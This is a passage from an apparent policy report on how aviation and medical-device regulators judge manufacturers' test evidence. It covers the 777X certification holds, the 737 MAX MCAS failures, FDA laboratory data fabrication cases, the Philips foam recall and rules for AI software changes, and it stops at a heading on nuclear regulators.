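The rest of the programme continued during the hold. On 3 November one 777-9 arrived in Bolivia to begin tests at an airport 3,104 metres above sea level, where the thin air reduces engine thrust and lift. Another had been flying crosswind tests in Iceland since late October, according to VietnamPlus' *Boeing thử nghiệm máy bay hai động cơ lớn nhất thế giới*. Boeing had also brought a third aircraft back into use to speed up the work. If a single authorization had covered all the flights, the FAA might have had to either stop them all or let the ETOPS tests go ahead on an unfinished engine.

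As of mid-November 2026, the 777-9 was still uncertified and the ETOPS hold appears to have remained in place. Boeing kept its target of a first delivery in 2027 when it reported results in late October, according to CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026* (2026). But Aviation Week's November podcast *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay. Singapore Airlines still expected its first aircraft in 2027, although CAPA's *Singapore Airlines confirms 777-9 delivery schedule remains unchanged* (2026) called the certification timeline uncertain.

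### What the hold points achieved and cost

The two holds had different results. In 2025 the FAA made Boeing finish its analysis before the next official flights. Nobody has publicly reported that this analysis revealed a defect, so crediting the hold with preventing one would be too strong. The hold did stop Boeing from using a large number of successful flights as a reason to put off the difficult questions.

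The case for the ETOPS hold is stronger, because the engine had a known fault. If Boeing had flown the tests with the original seal, the results would have come from an engine that no airline was going to receive. Boeing would then have had to argue that the results also applied to the engine with the new seal, or fly some of the tests again. The FAA did not discover the crack, but its hold prevented Boeing from gathering the long-range evidence before dealing with the crack.

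Delay on this scale is expensive. In October 2025, Boeing took a $4.9 billion charge on the 777X and moved the first delivery from 2026 to 2027. The charge covered compensation to customers, changes to aircraft it had already built and the cost of keeping production going for longer. It doesn't isolate the cost of the hold, because Boeing reassessed its production costs at the same time and some of the expense came from building aircraft before the design was approved. In April 2026, about 30 finished 777-9s needed changes before delivery, according to AFM's *Boeing delivers 143 aircraft in Q1 2026 and achieves 777-9 training device*.

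The delays have also affected airlines. Emirates has 270 Boeing 777X jets on order and hopes to receive its first in late 2027, with three to five in the first deliveries. Its president, Tim Clark, suggested in Khaleej Times' *Emirates hopes to get up to five Boeing 777X jets next year* (2026) that the airline could fall back on smaller Boeing 787s if there are further delays.

Costs like these put pressure on the regulator as well as the company. When Bloomberg reported Ortberg's September warning, Boeing's shares had fallen by as much as 6% that day. An official who withholds an authorization under such pressure needs clear legal authority and a reason that withstands scrutiny. The FAA had the authority, because Boeing can't deliver the aircraft without a certificate.

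Some of the cost probably came from uncertainty about what each phase required. Boeing's head of product development, Mike Sinnett, said in July 2026 that "certainty is more important than flow", and that two years earlier the path to certification had been less clear than the company wanted. Boeing has an interest in blaming the process, but the complaint is plausible because the company expected an authorization in the third quarter of 2025 and did not get it. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty by specifying, before a phase begins, which analyses and results it will need at the end. The company could then plan around the hold point, and the regulator would find it harder to relax the requirement once a delay had become expensive.

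## What did the 737 MAX reveal about letting a manufacturer judge its own evidence?

The FAA's caution over the 777X follows two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The FAA had certified the design in March 2017, and Boeing employees acting for the agency had made many of the certification findings.

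Three official inquiries examined how this happened, and all three concentrated on one piece of software. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) released its audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, in February 2021.

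### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX's engines differed in size and position from those on earlier 737s. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the new model handle like the old ones, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots.

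MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* explained that investigators suspect a single faulty sensor on each flight wrongly indicated an approaching stall, causing MCAS to lower the nose unnecessarily. In its own later review, the FAA (2022) listed safety issues that included MCAS's use of one sensor, the way it could reset and repeat its command, and how far it could move the stabiliser.

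Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed, an unusual manoeuvre in which the aircraft might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling requirements. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions, which meant it could also act in ordinary flight. The change significantly increased the software's ability to push the nose down, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020).

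### The assumption about pilots

Boeing's safety assessment depended on how quickly pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. The company assumed they would take four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move just over one degree in that time, which Boeing expected pilots to be able to overcome.

The figures came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and how to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figures. The three-second figure dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The review also cited NASA research in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event, and several FAA studies in which some private pilots took minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction.

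Boeing knew that the pilots' response time mattered. In 2016, after making MCAS more powerful, it revised its hazard assessment and concluded that a reaction time of more than ten seconds would be catastrophic because the pilot could not regain control. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reported that Boeing did not submit this assessment to the FAA. Pilots therefore had a margin of about six seconds between a manageable fault and a fatal one, in a cockpit where other alarms might be sounding.

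The four-second assumption also affected the design. Because Boeing did not expect an MCAS failure to be catastrophic, neither it nor the FAA called for important redundancies, as The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* (2020) reported. A more realistic reaction time would have made it much harder to justify relying on a single sensor.

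A second assumption made the calculated risk look smaller. Boeing classed the failure as hazardous, one level below catastrophic, so its probability had to be no more than one in ten million. The safety assessment multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by one in a thousand because the aircraft would rarely be in the relevant part of its flight envelope (its range of speeds and manoeuvres). This allowed the failure itself to have a probability as high as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered the one-in-a-thousand figure suitable for choosing flight test cases, its intended purpose, but not for this kind of calculation. The reduction was also logically flawed, because a false sensor reading can make the software behave as if the aircraft were in a rare condition when it is flying normally.

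### What the tests missed

Several of Boeing's tests examined the wrong conditions, and better ones might have exposed these assumptions. One test required Boeing to show that pilots could control the aircraft after the stabiliser had moved for three seconds. Boeing used a rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which moved the stabiliser 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate, it would have moved 0.81 degrees in the same time, about a third further. Even a test at 0.81 degrees would have been too lenient if pilots needed more than three seconds to respond.

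Some of the final flight tests in late 2016 also used the older, weaker version of MCAS, because Boeing was still updating the system. This was a failure of conformity, as airlines would fly a different version. The results may have been accurate for the older version, but they could not show how pilots would cope with the stronger one.

Nobody tested how ordinary crews would respond to MCAS. Boeing did not identify it as subject to the FAA's rule on equipment that crews use, so nobody designed human factors tests to examine whether pilots could understand the system and respond correctly. When members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried Boeing's engineering simulator, they found that it did not reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel. Crews must use this wheel if they lose electric control of the stabiliser, and it becomes harder to turn as speed increases and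 as the stabiliser moves further out of position.

### What the FAA knew

Some FAA staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the people who most needed to know did not. The agency's test pilots learned of the change while flying the aircraft in 2016. The engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know about it when he recommended letting Boeing approve the system, and the official who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual believed that it still worked as originally designed. It is therefore too simple to say that Boeing kept the change secret from the FAA.

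Boeing was responsible for much of this. Minutes of an internal meeting in June 2013 show that company officials decided to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system to avoid extra pilot training, which would have cost airlines money. The Columbian also reported that an internal analysis had found that the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor could be catastrophic, but judged the risk acceptable because such a failure was extremely unlikely. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document and did not submit it. Under the FAA's current guidance, a low probability of sensor failure would not make the risk acceptable if that failure alone could cause a catastrophe.

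The FAA's process for certifying modified aircraft made such gaps more likely. Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a change to an aircraft first approved in 1967, so it submitted many documents as revisions of older ones and scattered the description of MCAS among them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, which arrived around the time of the Type Inspection Authorization, the approval to begin official test flights. That was too late to influence the design. FAA managers told the inspector general that manufacturers often submit safety assessments this late.

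The process also only required Boeing to examine what it had changed and the parts those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous model, and MCAS did not alter them, so they fell outside the process. But the sensors could affect MCAS, and they did in both crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover areas "affecting a change".

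The FAA carried out its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. According to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), the agency's engineers concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing the analysis when the second aircraft crashed, and the FAA never finalised it. If the assessment was that unclear, the finding based on it was unsound whoever made it, because nobody could have checked the argument from the documents alone.

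### Pressure on the people making findings

The FAA delegated more of the work as certification went on. In late 2013, according to the inspector general, Boeing's ODA unit was responsible for 28 of the 87 certification plans. Three years later it had 79 of 91, and by March 2017 it had them all. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the initial share somewhat higher, at about 40%, but both inquiries found that the FAA later delegated work it had first kept. That work included safety documents on MCAS.

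It is less certain that managers pressured unit members into approving MCAS. The joint review found signs of undue pressure on members working on the MAX, and an FAA office had also interviewed members and required Boeing to take corrective action. But DOT OIG (2020), the inspector general's timeline from before the full audit, described the known problems with the delegation programme as "not specific to the 737 MAX 8", though they may have affected its certification. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that none of them related directly to work on the MAX. The later audit cited documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed for a quick finding without leaving enough time for review.

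There is good evidence that delegates at Boeing worked under pressure, but much less evidence that pressure caused the mistaken judgment on MCAS. An independent engineer who accepted the four-second assumption would probably have approved the design too. However, an independent engineer might have been more willing to question the assumption, and Boeing's procedures discouraged such questioning. A unit member with a concern first had to try to resolve it inside the unit. Members could contact FAA engineers directly only on technical matters, to understand an accepted method of showing compliance, and had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

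### Where the inquiries disagree

The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that both organisations had suggested the aircraft complied with the regulations, and argued that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft were clear evidence of a broken system. The joint review agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for modified aircraft, but asked the FAA to recheck whether the MAX met several requirements, including the one on stall demonstrations. The answer affects what regulators should fix, because the rules were inadequate if the aircraft complied, and at least one finding of compliance was wrong if it did not.

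The inquiries also blamed different things. The House staff described "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. Their report listed production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment among the causes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The joint review mostly described fragmented information and a habit of checking parts separately. Republican leaders on the House committee emphasised that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind that process needed to be re-examined.

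The House staff had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen formal interviews, which gave them better evidence of what Boeing's officials intended. The joint review had more technical expertise but spent only four weeks meeting in person and two weeks reviewing Boeing's documents. The 2013 minutes support the charge that Boeing deliberately played down MCAS. But concealment by Boeing cannot explain why the FAA's own test pilots and engineers had different information.

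### The case for keeping delegation

Still, the FAA could not simply take all the work back. At the time of the joint review, its Boeing oversight office had 45 people, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500. The office had to supervise that unit and make the FAA's own findings for five families of airliner. It assigned two technical staff to each family, and some of them were new to the work. Even a much larger office would have needed outside expertise.

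Airliners were also very safe under this system. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, noted in its covering letter that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. US airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years. Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work. The review's members concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, provided the regulator stays sufficiently involved.

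This record shows that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but not that it is safe for every kind of finding. Most flights in those years used long-serving designs, and maintenance, pilot training and air traffic control also contributed to safety. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not anticipated. The joint review team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had understood MCAS, they would probably have examined this use more closely and noticed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. This judgment is counterfactual, but it fits the evidence better than a general argument against delegation. The FAA's mistake was to delegate a novel, safety-critical function before its own engineers understood it.

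### Reform after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 to strengthen the FAA's oversight. Earlier that year, Senators Roger Wicker and Maria Cantwell had introduced a bill whose aims closely matched the failures over MCAS. It would have tightened supervision of company employees who work on the FAA's behalf, ensured that they could speak freely with the agency's staff, and made the FAA rethink how it evaluates risks that arise when pilots and automated systems work together.

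The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. It also began setting up an office to ensure that manufacturers' supervisors do not put undue pressure on delegates. In mid-2026, two recommendations were still open on DOT OIG's public record. One was to update the rule for modified aircraft, under which the unchanged sensors had been overlooked, so that it deals with new technology.

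Even when a regulator takes testing back from the manufacturer, the test is a weak check if the manufacturer can influence the people taking part. While the FAA was re-evaluating the MAX after the crashes, it used a simulator to test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, drawing partly on whistleblowers, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests. If the staff were right, Boeing had interfered with the measurement that would have corrected its original error.

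### Alternating weeks in the factory

In 2025 the FAA began comparing Boeing's judgment with its own. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft of both types, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA expected this to give its inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly.

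The FAA (2026) announced on 17 July that production quality findings over the previous eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. Boeing regained full authority to issue them for both types on 20 July. The FAA would continue its inspections and audits.

Alternating weeks is a sensible way to make this comparison because the same factories and workers produced the aircraft in both sets of weeks, so a gradual improvement in production would affect both about equally. If the FAA had handled one year and Boeing the next, nobody could have told whether a difference in results came from the inspectors or the aircraft.

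But the FAA did not publish how many aircraft each side checked, how many defects each side found or how serious they were. It also did not define "comparable". If the numbers were small, a real difference could easily go unnoticed. Suppose each side checked 200 aircraft, and the FAA's inspectors would be expected to find serious defects in four of them, but Boeing's in two, because they missed half. In about one comparison in four, Boeing's inspectors would still find at least as many defects as the FAA's.

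The FAA also did not explain how it chose the aircraft that Boeing could certify, or why it cited eight months when the arrangement had lasted more than nine. Boeing knew which weeks it would be certifying aircraft and had a strong reason to be careful then. Its unit may be less thorough now that the comparison is over. Similar findings could also mean that Boeing and the FAA missed the same defects. The FAA could have run a stronger check by having its inspectors examine a random sample of aircraft that Boeing had already passed, without knowing what Boeing's unit had found. The FAA's announcement mentions no such check.

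Even a perfect result would be weak evidence of how well Boeing judges a new design. Before an airworthiness certificate is issued, inspectors mainly compare the finished aircraft with the approved design. MCAS, which depended on one sensor, was part of that design, so an honest inspector would have passed a MAX built exactly to specification in 2018.

Design findings are also harder to compare in this way. A factory produces many similar aircraft, so two sets of inspectors can work on similar samples. A company designs a system like MCAS once, and a mistake may not come to light for years. The FAA could have its own engineers and Boeing's unit separately assess the same design from the same documents, then compare their reasoning. This would take more engineers and would not reveal an assumption that both sides shared, but it would test the kind of judgment that failed in the MAX.

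### The last two MAX models

The FAA approved the 737-7, the smallest MAX, in August 2026 after reviewing it for more than eight years, and approved the 737-10 on 20 October. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) described the 737-10 as the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 Act. The FAA required changes to the 737-10's flight control system, including an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor, to meet the Act's requirements and recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026), existing MAX aircraft will also get these improvements over the coming years.

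These changes directly address a known cause of the crashes. They are weaker evidence that the FAA would now catch a different mistaken assumption in a new design, because everyone involved in certifying the 737-10 already knew to look at the angle-of-attack system. The FAA faced a smaller, less familiar problem in late September, when Boeing disclosed a fault in the latest update to the MAX's navigation software. The agency decided that the fault was not a safety concern and did not require a fix before certification. That judgment could be wrong, but this time the agency knew about the fault before it approved the aircraft.

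## When does the FDA accept or reject a device maker's tests?

The FDA makes several decisions about a device such as a heart valve, and before each one it looks at the company's results so far. It does this because the company eventually has to put the valve into patients to learn how well it works, and nobody can measure the risk to the first patients beforehand. An airliner manufacturer, by contrast, can fly a new plane for thousands of hours before it carries a passenger.

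### From bench tests to patients

| Stage | What the company must show | What the FDA can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bench and animal tests | That the design and materials are sound enough to try in people | Nothing yet, but it can reject the results later |
| Investigational device exemption (permission to use an unapproved device in a human study) | That the expected benefits justify the risks and the study is sound | The first human use |
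| Early feasibility study (a few patients, with a design that may still change) | How the device behaves in the body and what needs redesigning | Further implants, if new risks appear |
| Staged enrolment | Acceptable results in the first group of patients | Enrolment of the next group |
| Pivotal trial (the main study of safety and effectiveness) | That the device does what the company intends in the patients who will use it | The trial, if the risks become unacceptable |
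| Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | Sale |
| Follow-up | That the device still performs acceptably in ordinary use | Continued sale |

At 70 beats a minute, a heart valve opens and closes about 37 million times a year, so engineers wear valves out in machines that run much faster than a heart. They also check whether the materials harm cells or cause allergic reactions, and they usually implant the valve in animals. A company can do all this without the FDA's permission, but it needs the results to get permission for a human study. Once the company applies, the FDA has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the study may begin once an ethics committee agrees.

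An early feasibility study can start with less bench evidence than a larger trial. The company must explain why more bench testing would teach it little, and it must add protections for the patients. The FDA may also approve a study for only a small first group and require the company to report on those patients before enrolling anyone else. This hold point limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt.

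The FDA can allow a trial without accepting its results as proof. Since 2012, US law has barred the agency from refusing a study just because its design may not support a later approval. A trial can be safe enough to run but too small or too short to support approval, so companies have good reason to discuss the protocol (the study's written plan) with the FDA before they spend years on the trial.

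After the pivotal trial, the company submits all its evidence in an application for premarket approval. For a new kind of device, the FDA may consult an advisory panel of doctors, statisticians and other experts who work for neither the company nor the agency. The panel questions the company and the FDA's staff, usually in public, and gives the agency a second opinion on the evidence, but the agency makes the decision.

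Even a good trial leaves rare harms undetected. If none of 300 patients suffers a particular complication, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by the 3/n formula. If 50,000 people then receive the valve, 500 of them could suffer it. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Aboy and Minssen therefore describe tests before sale as a baseline, to which evidence from ordinary use is added. The FDA can require follow-up studies as a condition of approval and can withdraw an approval, but valves that have already been implanted are hard to remove.

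### The shorter route

Most devices that need the FDA's permission skip this sequence and take the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not make it less safe or effective or raise new kinds of safety questions. Many of these applications include no human trial.

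Comparing a new device with an older one is sensible for a slightly different syringe, because decades of use have already shown most of what a trial could. But the older device may itself have reached the market by comparison. After several rounds, small differences can add up to a large one that nobody has tested as a whole. The FAA had a similar problem when it certified the 737 MAX as a change to an older design.

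The FDA also lets outside organisations review some 510(k) applications. They recommend a decision and the agency makes the final one, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Issues Cautionary Reminder to Medical Device Manufacturers* explained. (In Europe, private certifiers approve many devices themselves, and one certified the French company whose breast implants turned out to contain industrial silicone.) The FDA has been changing the programme so that its staff don't routinely repeat the outside reviews. That saves work only if the reviews are good. In September 2026, *Medical Devices*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for stronger policies on auditing the reviewers.

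### What makes company data usable

The FDA's evidence rule, 21 CFR 860.7, defines "valid scientific evidence" fairly broadly. Well-controlled trials qualify, but so can partly controlled studies, well-documented case histories and significant human experience with a device already on sale. Isolated case reports, unsupported opinions and reports with too little detail to evaluate do not qualify. The rule accommodates devices that nobody could test in a blinded trial, and under it FDA reviewers judge whether valid evidence is also sufficient.

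A separate set of rules, known as good laboratory practice or Part 58, governs laboratory and animal studies. Each study needs a written protocol and a single study director, who is responsible for how staff carry out and report the study. The director must ensure that staff record all the data accurately, including anything unexpected. A quality assurance unit inspects the work during the study and checks that the final report matches the raw data. These rules are meant to let an outsider reconstruct what happened, but they don't establish whether the laboratory chose the right test.

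FDA inspectors visit laboratories and the hospitals that run trials. At a hospital, they can compare patients' records with the data the company submitted, which could reveal complications missing from the application. The same inspection programme covers data for human-study permissions, premarket approvals and 510(k) applications.

### Results copied from other studies

In February 2024, the FDA warned that a growing number of outside laboratories, including many in China and India, were producing results that were fabricated, copied from other device submissions or otherwise unreliable. In *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), the agency told device makers to verify all results from outside laboratories themselves, even when the laboratory was accredited under the FDA's own voluntary scheme. It acknowledged that a device maker may struggle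 to tell whether a laboratory has copied data from another company's application. The FDA can spot this much more easily because it receives both applications.

*Bad Labs! Bad Labs?*, by two regulatory specialists (Lenz and Mullen, 2024), criticized the warning for giving companies little help in identifying bad laboratories. The criticism was fair, because a company can look for implausible numbers in its own report but cannot search its competitors' files.

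Six days after the warning, inspectors arrived at Mid-Link, a testing company in Tianjin. According to FDA's *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), they found records in which many animals in the same study had gained exactly 0.5 grams between weighings. If ten different gains were equally likely, the chance of five animals all gaining the same amount would be one in 10,000. Mid-Link's president and a study director agreed that the figures were impossible. They said that when the scale would not settle, technicians had added a number to the previous day's weight. Sick animals often lose weight, so an invented gain could hide the effect that a toxicity test is meant to detect.

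Other faults were closer to careless work than invention:

- In a test for substances that cause fever, staff had no record of calibrating the thermometers before use, although a pass depended on changes of less than half a degree.
- In an allergy test, patches holding the material had fallen off some guinea pigs into their bedding.
- In one toxicity study, the animals in every cage had the numbers one to five, and nobody had written down the cage. The records could not show which animals had received the test material.

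Careless testing can make a device look safe, because a guinea pig can't react to a patch that is no longer touching its skin. Tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models can also give reassuring results when they are done carelessly.

The FDA found evidence of outright copying when it compared reports. Cell tests from different dates had identical or nearly identical results, and different groups of guinea pigs had the same sets of weights. A study of a surgical device in pigs contained implausible figures for bleeding and weight gain. In December 2024 the agency asked Mid-Link what explained the anomalies, why the firm's own checks had missed them, and whether other studies had the same problem. Mid-Link replied with a plan to investigate. The FDA judged that this answered none of its questions, refused a meeting for the time being, and rejected all study data from the firm until the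 firm had dealt with the problems (FDA, 2025).

Inspectors found different problems at a second laboratory, SDWH in Suzhou. FDA's *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024) described a cell test in which staff had measured six samples at each concentration but used and reported only five. Leaving out one result can turn a fail into a pass. For example, if a material needed an average cell survival of at least 70% to pass, results of 75%, 74%, 73%, 72%, 71% and 49% would average 69% and fail. Without the 49%, they would average 73% and pass. The FDA did not establish that SDWH had dropped unfavourable results, and the laboratory investigated but never found out why staff had omitted results.

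SDWH had discovered duplicated data in its reports before the inspectors came. It retrained the people who edited the reports, but not the study directors or quality staff who had signed them, and it hadn't corrected the reports by the end of the inspection. In another study, a customer had asked SDWH to change the description of the tested material in the final report from one plastic to another. The two plastics look too different for anyone to have swapped them by accident. This is a failure of conformity, because a reader of the report could not know which material the animals had received.

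The FDA also found "highly improbable" guinea pig data from SDWH, according to MedTech Dive. In May 2025, the FDA announced that it would reject all data from both laboratories.

In a third case, FDA (2026) rejected all data from CCIC Huatongwei, also in Suzhou, in June 2026, after inspectors visited the laboratory in January 2025. The laboratory had reported identical tissue findings from studies of different device components. In its toxicity tests, every mouse gained weight at every weighing. Some handwritten records of daily observations had the same pen strokes and signatures from week to week, with only the week number and date changed, and the FDA concluded that staff had photocopied them. The laboratory attributed the tissue findings to a pathologist who had since resigned. Some of the documents it sent in its defence came from SDWH, whose data the FDA was already rejecting.

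Photocopied observations and invented weights are fabrication, while missing calibration records and loose patches are bad laboratory practice. The FDA's formal conclusion about each firm covers both, because it refers to results that were copied or data that were "falsified or otherwise invalid". The FDA only had to decide that it could no longer trust the data, without proving who intended to deceive. That is much easier to show, and it is probably the right standard for a regulator that has to protect patients.

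The penalty also affects device makers that did nothing wrong. The FDA has been unable to authorise some devices because their applications relied on unreliable data, and one bad set of results casts doubt on the whole application. MedTech Dive reported that, after the first two warning letters, the FDA also began checking how the findings affected past submissions. Rejecting all of a laboratory's studies may exclude some sound ones, but the FDA cannot reliably identify them if the records are false.

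The FDA caught these laboratories because it had the individual animals' weights as well as the conclusions, could compare many applications and could visit the site. It could not have detected the copying from a one-page summary stating that the material was not toxic. The copying was also crude, and a more careful forger could have varied the numbers at random. The three firms on FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* may therefore not be a good guide to how common the problem is.

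### Honest tests that were not enough

In June 2021, Philips recalled ventilators and machines for treating sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The recall affected 15 million devices, which contained noise-reducing foam that could break down. Patients might then inhale or swallow black particles or breathe in harmful chemicals. At the FDA's request, Philips tested the foam further, using five independent laboratories. Philips concluded that exposure to the particles and chemicals was unlikely to cause appreciable harm.

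The FDA disagreed. The head of its device centre said Philips's tests and analysis were not adequate to fully evaluate the risks, and Philips agreed to do more (FDA, *CDRH Provides Update on Philips June 2021 Recall*, 2023). Philips (2023) emphasised that the FDA had called the testing extensive and had expressed no concerns about its validity or objectivity.

Both statements can be true, because a laboratory can accurately measure what a piece of foam gives off in a week without knowing what a patient will breathe in over several years. The FDA objected that the tests covered too little. It did not allege fraud, and the laboratories' independence did not resolve its objection. The agency did not specify in its statement which risks remained open, so outsiders could not easily judge how far short Philips had fallen.

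The replacement foam also had a problem with its test evidence. The FDA had approved Philips's plan to repair the machines with silicone foam, partly on the basis of tests the company submitted in June 2021. Inspectors who visited a Philips factory later that year learned that the silicone foam in a similar device sold abroad had failed a test for chemical emissions, according to FDA's *Foam Testing Summary for Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*. The agency had not had this information before. Similar tests on the US devices had produced acceptable results. The FDA did not accuse Philips of concealment in describing this, but the episode shows that a regulator that reviews only what a company submits can miss a failed test on a closely related product, which may matter as much as a pass on the product under review.

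By then patients already had machines with the new foam. The FDA asked Philips to hire an independent laboratory, and advised patients to keep using the machines in the meantime because stopping treatment might do them more harm. A regulator can keep a new device off the market if its tests are inadequate, but once patients depend on the device, the regulator has to choose between the risk of continued use and the risk of stopping treatment, and it can't measure either risk well.

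In April 2024, a federal court entered a consent decree (a binding settlement) that restricted the production and sale of new machines at several Philips facilities until the company met certain requirements. The additional tests of the original foam were still under way then, almost three years after the recall.

### Software that keeps changing

The FDA normally requires a new application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process is poorly suited to medical software because a company may want to update it every few weeks, while a heart valve stays the same after approval.

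The FDA first tried shifting its attention from the product to the company. In 2017, it started the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot with nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche. The FDA would have assessed how well a company developed and monitored its software, and companies it trusted could then have released some products with a shorter review or none. The pilot ended in 2022, when the FDA concluded that it would need a new law to put the approach into practice.

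Legal authority alone would not have made Pre-Cert work. A company's good record is some evidence about its next product, but weaker evidence than one might hope, as Littlewood and Strigini found for development methods. Boeing, for example, had a long record of building safe airliners before the MAX. Monitoring after release could have caught some faulty software, but only after patients had used it.

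Congress chose a narrower solution in December 2022, when it gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans. In these plans, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, the results each must achieve and the possible effects on patients. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The company can later make a listed change without a new application if it follows the plan and the new version passes the tests.

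Suppose a company makes a program that looks for tumours on scans and wants to retrain it every year on new images. The plan might require each new version to find at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The company runs the test and decides whether the program has passed, but the FDA has approved the test and the pass mark before anyone knows the result.

The company could still get a poor version through by trying often enough. If each poor version has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tests 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A good plan would limit the number of attempts, or require fresh test scans and a record of every failure. The plan also covers only changes the company foresaw.

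Generative AI makes both the changes and the tests harder to specify, because a model that writes free text can give a very wide range of answers. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices in August 2026. MedTech Dive reported afterwards that no device on the US market yet used the technology in a regulated way. Under the approach in the paper, the FDA would rate a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A device used by patients might need stricter controls than one used by doctors, since patients are less likely to recognise a mistake.

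Before sale, the FDA would evaluate the device's competence first through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and then through clinical confirmation. Monitoring after sale would depend on the risk. The clinical step matters because a model that answers written questions well may still mislead a worried patient who describes the symptoms badly.

The paper's 26 questions also cover master files for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). A master file normally lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that a device maker can refer to in its own application without seeing it. If the FDA adopted this for foundation models, an AI developer could give the agency its test results directly. But the results would describe the general model, and the device maker would still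 have to show that they applied to its product, much as a helicopter maker must when it reuses a part from an older helicopter.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a request for early views, with comments due by 19 October 2026. It leaves open whether the approaches would need new legal powers, the same question on which Pre-Cert ended.

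Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, so that newer and better versions reach patients sooner, and comments are due by 1 December, ExecutiveGov reported. Unlike a change control plan, rolling review could deal with changes that nobody foresaw when the FDA approved the device. Its value as a safeguard would depend on whether a company had to wait for the FDA's answer before releasing an update. Requiring companies to wait would mean the FDA needed enough reviewers to keep pace with the software, but otherwise patients could already be using a version by the time the agency found that the company's tests were inadequate.

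## How do nuclear regulators accept a reactor vendor's experiments?

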